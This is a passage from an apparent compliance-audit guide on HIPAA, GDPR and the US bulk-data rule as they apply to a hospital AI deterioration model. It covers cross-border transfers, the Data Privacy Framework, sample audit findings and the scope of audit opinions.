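| Supplier's role | HIPAA: usually business associate. GDPR: controller, if it trains its own product | HIPAA: business associate. GDPR: processor |
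| Data without names | HIPAA: exempt after either legal test. GDPR: exempt only if nobody is identifiable | Live data identify patients under both |
| Storage | HIPAA: no maximum. GDPR: as long as the purpose requires | The same |
| Patients' rights | HIPAA: normally none over the training file. GDPR: access, sometimes erasure or objection | HIPAA: access and correction. GDPR: wider access, correction, sometimes erasure |
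| Automated decisions | Not relevant | HIPAA: no rule. GDPR: Article 22 |
| Breach reports | HIPAA: within 60 days. GDPR: within 72 hours | The same |

### When GDPR applies to a US supplier

The auditor has to show that GDPR applies to the supplier itself before reporting a GDPR finding against it. Article 3 sets out two main grounds. GDPR covers processing in the context of an EU office's activities, wherever the computing takes place, so it may cover a model that a supplier trains in Ohio and sells through a team in Munich. It also covers companies with no EU office if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

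Working for the German hospital does not by itself bring the supplier under GDPR. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on Extraterritorial Application of the GDPR* explains that a processor outside the EU instead takes on its duties through the Article 28 contract. If the supplier breaks that contract, the auditor may therefore have a finding only against the hospital. Mondaq's *EDPB Adopts Final Guidelines On GDPR ExtraTerritoriality* notes that GDPR does cover the processor directly if the controller is also outside the EU and targets people inside it.

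It is less clear whether GDPR covers the supplier when it trains its own product. The supplier sells to hospitals, so it does not obviously offer a service to patients. A better argument for coverage is that the processing involves monitoring, because the EDPB gives regular reporting on a person's health as an example. The supplier could answer that the hospital does the monitoring and that training comes later. But Article 3 covers processing "related to" monitoring, and the 12-month store comes straight from the live feed. A lawyer should settle this before the auditor writes the finding.

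If GDPR applies through this second route, the supplier normally has to appoint a representative in the EU (EDPB, *Guidelines 3/2018*, 2019), and the auditor can check this with one question.

### Sending German records to the United States

A hospital with a valid legal ground for sharing records still needs a separate safeguard to transfer them outside the European Economic Area. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) sets out three criteria that must all hold for a transfer: GDPR applies to the sender's processing, the sender discloses the data or makes them available to another controller or processor, and the recipient is outside the area.

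"Makes them available" includes remote access. If the German live data sit on a server in Frankfurt and an engineer in Ohio can open them, the hospital is transferring data to the United States. The EDPB said this explicitly in its 2021 recommendations on transfers, using technical support as the example. If a German doctor reads a chart at a conference in Boston, that is not a transfer, because the doctor is part of the hospital. But JD Supra points out that companies in the same group can count as separate parties, so a supplier's German subsidiary cannot assume that access by its American parent is exempt from the transfer rules.

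#### The Data Privacy Framework

The simplest safeguard is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough. Its July 2023 decision on the United States covers only organisations that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework and publicly committed to its rules. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reports more than 3,700 such organisations in November 2026.

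The auditor looks up the supplier on the US Department of Commerce's public list and checks that its certification was active on the date of each transfer. The German hospital sent its training records in September 2023, so a supplier that joined in 2024 cannot rely on the framework for that transfer.

The framework may not last. The Court of Justice struck down both of its predecessors, the second in 2020, because US surveillance practices did not meet EU standards, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025). Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, challenged the current framework over bulk collection by US intelligence agencies and the independence of the US body that hears complaints about that collection. The EU's General Court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. His appeal, set out in EUR-Lex's *Appeal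 brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025), was still pending in November 2026.

A newer problem is the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026 that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework, and EU law requires such oversight to be independent. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) counts 259 places where the adequacy decision relies on the FTC, and calls on the European Commission to withdraw the decision. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, EDPB chair Talus (2026) asked the European Commission to assess the ruling's effect closely.

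Officials from both sides said in November that the framework was safe. Duball quotes the American official, Alex Greenstein, as saying that the FTC remains able and obliged to enforce the law. This answer is weak because the objection concerns the FTC's independence, not its powers. Verfassungsblog (2026) argues that the power to dismiss commissioners without cause rules out anything close to the European standard of independence.

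The adequacy decision is valid until the Commission withdraws it or the Court annuls it, so an auditor cannot report a finding against a hospital for relying on it. The auditor should still recommend a second safeguard, because the 2020 judgment gave companies no time to adjust.

#### Standard clauses and the transfer assessment

The usual second safeguard is the Commission's standard contractual clauses. The current set dates from 2021 and has four versions for different pairs of roles. The auditor checks that the version matches what the supplier does. Controller-to-processor clauses suit live scoring, but they do not cover a supplier that trains its own product. The Commission wrote the clauses for recipients not directly subject to GDPR, so a supplier that is directly subject to it under Article 3 needs advice on which clauses it can use.

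The parties must also assess in writing whether US law and practice would stop the supplier from keeping its promises. A useful assessment lists the surveillance laws that could apply to the supplier and its cloud host, and explains what would protect the records. Encryption with keys held in Europe protects a backup well, but it does not protect live data that the supplier has to read to score patients.

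Louisa Klingvall, the Commission official whom Duball quotes, said that the *Slaughter* ruling does not affect standard clauses. She is right about that ruling, but Latombe's case concerns surveillance. If the Court annuls the framework on that ground, the hospital will have to redo its transfer assessment, which probably relies on the same American safeguards.

German law can also make the clauses insufficient. Section 393 of the fifth book of the Social Code, in force since 2024, applies to providers in the statutory health system. They may use cloud services outside Europe for health data only in countries that have an adequacy decision or that German law treats as equivalent to EU states. If the framework is invalidated, the German hospital may have to stop using servers in the United States, whatever contract it has signed.

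### The US rule on bulk health data

The United States has its own limits on where patient data may go. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), which took effect on 8 April 2025, restricts bulk data access by China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and by "covered persons" connected with them. Healthcare Law Insights' *Department of Justice Bulk Sensitive Personal Data Transfer Rule* (2026) puts the threshold at more than 10,000 US persons within 12 months for health data and more than 100 for human genomic data.

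The rule applies even to de-identified, anonymised or encrypted data, so the 300,000 American admissions remain subject to it after they meet Safe Harbor and HIPAA no longer covers them.

A US company may not knowingly sell or license such data to a covered person. It may employ a covered person or buy services from one only if it meets security requirements set by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. For example, if the supplier pays a software firm in China to maintain its training database, it must meet those requirements in full. HIPAA sometimes lets a company replace an addressable control with an equivalent, but a company that substitutes its own measures for CISA's requirements violates the rule. The rule also bans covered persons' access to bulk genomic data altogether.

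To check this, the auditor asks where everyone with access lives and who owns the companies they work for. Citizenship alone doesn't reliably show who is a covered person. Under the rule, a Chinese citizen living in Ohio is a US person, and a Russian citizen living in Germany is not normally a covered person unless they work for one.

The Department of Justice also gives the example of a chatbot trained on bulk health data. If a company licenses the chatbot worldwide, including to covered persons, and should know that it can reproduce the training data, the licence is a prohibited transaction. The deterioration model is only weakly comparable because it returns only a score. It would be more comparable if the supplier added written explanations, which the supplier should test for memorised text before selling them abroad. If a US company licenses data to a foreign buyer outside the six countries,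 such as one in Germany, the contract must forbid resale to those countries and to covered persons. The company must report a suspected breach of that clause within 14 days.

The rule exempts some clinical investigations, device authorisations and federally funded work. A hospital should check what its grant covers, because a grant that pays only for equipment does not exempt a separate contract with a foreign laboratory. Civil penalties can reach $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Universities are still setting up their procedures. Daily Bruin's *UCLA to limit data sharing with ‘countries of concern’* (2026) reports that UCLA announced a review process in October 2026. The audit report should list violations of this rule in their own section, since they breach neither HIPAA nor GDPR.

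### Whether to apply the stricter rule

Organisations under both laws often hear that they should apply the stricter rule everywhere. This works well for deadlines, because an early answer breaks neither law. From 19 July 2027, a shared records team could answer access requests within HIPAA's 15 days and correction requests within GDPR's one month, and report breaches to regulators within 72 hours. Following GDPR's deadlines alone would not be enough, because HIPAA's limit for access requests is shorter.

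One contract can include HIPAA's ten terms and everything in Article 28(3) of GDPR. But the HIPAA term that gives HHS access to the supplier's books should cover only the American records, because Article 48 of GDPR limits disclosures to foreign authorities.

Following the stricter law doesn't work when one law sets a minimum retention period and the other a maximum. Suppose the scores used in patients' care exist only in the supplier's logs. Deleting American patients' scores early could break a state law on keeping medical records, but the supplier must delete its copy of German patients' scores once nobody needs it. No single retention period satisfies both laws, so the supplier has to label each record with its hospital and run two deletion schedules.

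Data can be anonymous under GDPR without being de-identified under HIPAA, even though GDPR's test looks stricter. Suppose a file has only two columns, the date of admission and whether the patient deteriorated. If the 300,000 American admissions span five years, each date has about 164 patients, of whom about eight deteriorated. No patient stands out, and the file could well be anonymous under GDPR. It still fails HIPAA's Safe Harbor, which forbids any date more precise than the year. The US group would have to remove the dates or obtain an Expert Determination.

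### Separating the two sets of records

A supplier can avoid some of these conflicts by changing how it trains the model.

| Remedy | What it solves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | An order to delete one model leaves the other in use | Each model needs its own legal ground and learns from fewer patients |
| Training at each site | No central copy of the records | Both countries' patients still shape one set of parameters |
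| One model on anonymous data | GDPR no longer covers the training itself | Anonymising needs a legal ground, and the model may predict less well |

Suppliers tend to oversell federated learning, which trains the model at each site. German patients' records can still leave traces in the finished model. Anonymizing the records would solve more of the problem, but it may reduce accuracy too much, and the Justice Department's rule would still cover the American records.

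Separate models suit the example best. The supplier would retrain on the American admissions alone, starting from new parameters, and the German hospital would test the resulting model on its own patients. If it predicted poorly, the hospital could train a German model as its own research project under the Health Data Use Act, with the supplier working only on the hospital's instructions. The German model would learn from 5,000 patients who deteriorated instead of 20,000, so the hospital would need to take particular care when checking small groups, such as dialysis patients.

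### Grading and wording findings

Neither law has a scale for grading audit findings. The auditor should write one before the fieldwork starts, so that the client cannot argue about the definitions once it has seen the results. A simple scale might be:

| Grade | When it applies | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Patients face serious harm, or an unlawful use is still going on | Stop or restrict the use at once |
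| Major | The breach affects many patients, or an important control does not work | 30 days |
| Minor | The breach has little effect on patients | 90 days |
| Observation | There is a risk but no breach of a named requirement | None |

A reason for the 30 days is that, under HIPAA, HHS may not penalise a violation that did not involve wilful neglect if the organisation corrects it within 30 days of when it knew, or should have known, about it.

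The grade reflects the effect on patients, not the strength of the evidence. If the evidence for a serious breach is weak, the auditor should gather more or report the matter as an open question, because calling the breach "minor" would mislead readers.

A finding should state the requirement, the evidence, the cause, the effect, the remedy and the deadline. "Access controls need improvement" includes none of these, so an engineer who reads it will not know what to do. The cause usually takes the most work to establish. "Human error" is rarely enough, because the hospital needs to know why nobody caught the error. The remedy should describe a result that the auditor can test later and leave the choice of software to the hospital.

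### Four findings on the deterioration model

Suppose the auditor issues the report on 1 February 2027. The German hospital now keeps its live data on servers in Frankfurt, and the supplier's framework certification lapsed on 30 September 2026.

| Finding 1 | Nursing notes outside the waiver (major) |
|---|---|
| Requirement | HIPAA, sections 164.502(a) and 164.512(i) |
| Evidence | The review board approved structured data only. The export file also contains nursing notes, and the US group could show no other ground for sending them. |
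| Cause | The export program copied whole tables, and nobody compared the file with the approval. |
| Effect | The supplier received notes on up to 300,000 admissions without permission. HIPAA presumes a breach. |
| Remedy | The supplier isolates the notes and stops training on them. The US group completes the four-factor assessment and notifies patients, HHS and any media it must inform, unless it can show a low probability of compromise. |
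| Deadline | Isolation by 3 February. Any notices without unreasonable delay, and by 15 March at the latest, 60 days after the auditor told the group. |

GDPR does not come into this finding, because the notes describe patients of an American hospital.

| Finding 2 | Access to German records from Ohio (critical) |
|---|---|
| Requirement | GDPR, Articles 44 and 46 |
| Evidence | On 20 January an engineer in Ohio opened a German patient's record while the auditor watched. Logs show 212 such sessions since 1 October. The contract contains no standard clauses. |
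| Cause | The hospital and the supplier both believed that a server in Frankfurt ruled out a transfer. |
| Effect | Staff in the United States can read current patients' records without a recognised safeguard. |
| Remedy | The supplier blocks access from the United States. Before restoring it, the hospital puts a valid safeguard in place and checks that German law allows the arrangement. |
| Deadline | Block access on the day of the report. |

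HIPAA has no general ban on access from abroad. If an engineer in Germany opened American records for the supplier, the auditor would check the contracts and access rights but would not need to look for a transfer safeguard.

| Finding 3 | Ninety unused fields (minor) |
|---|---|
| Requirement | HIPAA, section 164.502(b). GDPR, Articles 5(1)(c) and 25(2) |
| Evidence | Both hospitals send 410 fields. The model reads 320, and no other part of the service uses the remaining 90. |
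| Cause | The supplier gives every customer the same feed template, and neither hospital reviewed it. |
| Effect | The supplier keeps needless details about each patient for 12 months. |
| Remedy | The hospitals remove the fields from the feed, and the supplier deletes the stored values. |
| Deadline | 3 May |

This is the only one of the four that breaches both laws. It still needs a separate answer for each law, because the German hospital must be able to prove that it needs each of the 320 remaining fields.

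| Finding 4 | "Anonymous" model without adequate evidence (major) |
|---|---|
| Requirement | GDPR, Article 5(2), for the controller of the training |
| Evidence | The supplier relied on an average membership result of 52%. In two repeated tests, the same 40 German patients scored above 95%. |
| Cause | The supplier's release procedure asks only for an average. |
| Effect | The hospital gave the model file less protection than it gives patient records. |
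| Remedy | Both organisations treat the file as personal data. The controller tests every patient's exposure before anyone calls a version anonymous. |
| Deadline | New protection by 3 March. Tests before the next release. |

For the 90 exposed American patients, the auditor reports an observation under HIPAA.

### The audit opinion and its expiry

An audit opinion is the auditor's overall conclusion. An opinion on design covers whether the controls, as they stood on one date, would meet the requirements if everyone followed them. An opinion on operation covers whether the controls worked over a period. Many suppliers already have SOC 2 reports, which follow an American accounting standard for service companies and use the same distinction. A Type 1 report covers design, and a Type 2 report also covers operation, often over six to twelve months.

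The auditor can read the supplier's deletion program on 1 February and conclude that it would remove live data after 12 months. To say that it did so from August to January, the auditor has to check all six monthly runs. A daily log review was due 184 times in the same period. If the auditor picks 59 of those days at random and finds a proper review on each, the auditor can rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. For a system that went live last week, the auditor can give an opinion only on design.

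The auditor should give a separate opinion for each law. On these findings, the US group might comply with HIPAA "except for findings 1 and 3", while the German hospital would receive an adverse opinion under GDPR as long as the access from Ohio continues. A joint score such as "85% compliant" would hide this difference. In each opinion, the auditor also lists the hospitals, the period, the version of the law and the checksum of the model file.

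An opinion on a past period remains a record of that period, but the hospitals cannot rely on it for a system that has since changed. These changes end its validity for the parts they affect:

| Change | What the auditor tests again |
|---|---|
| Retraining | The new training file, memorisation and accuracy for each patient group |
| A new hospital | Legal grounds, contracts, notices, transfers and the way staff use alerts |
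| A new data source, such as wearable monitors | Legal ground, need for the data and de-identification |
| An update to another company's model inside the product | Output, storage of prompts and the other company's contract |

A change in the law can also make an audit's conclusions out of date. If the Court of Justice annuls the Data Privacy Framework, any conclusion that relied on it stops being useful that day. The hospitals should therefore agree to tell the auditor about such changes, and the opinion should have an end date even if nobody reports one. A supplier that retrains every three months needs a short retest each time rather than a full audit.

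The last change in the table is the easiest to miss. If the supplier uses an outside language model to shorten nursing notes, the company that runs that model can replace it overnight under the same name, and the checksum of the supplier's own model file won't reveal the change. The contract should fix the version and require notice before any change. The hospital can also run the same 50 invented notes through the system every week, with random variation switched off, and call the auditor if the summaries differ from earlier ones.
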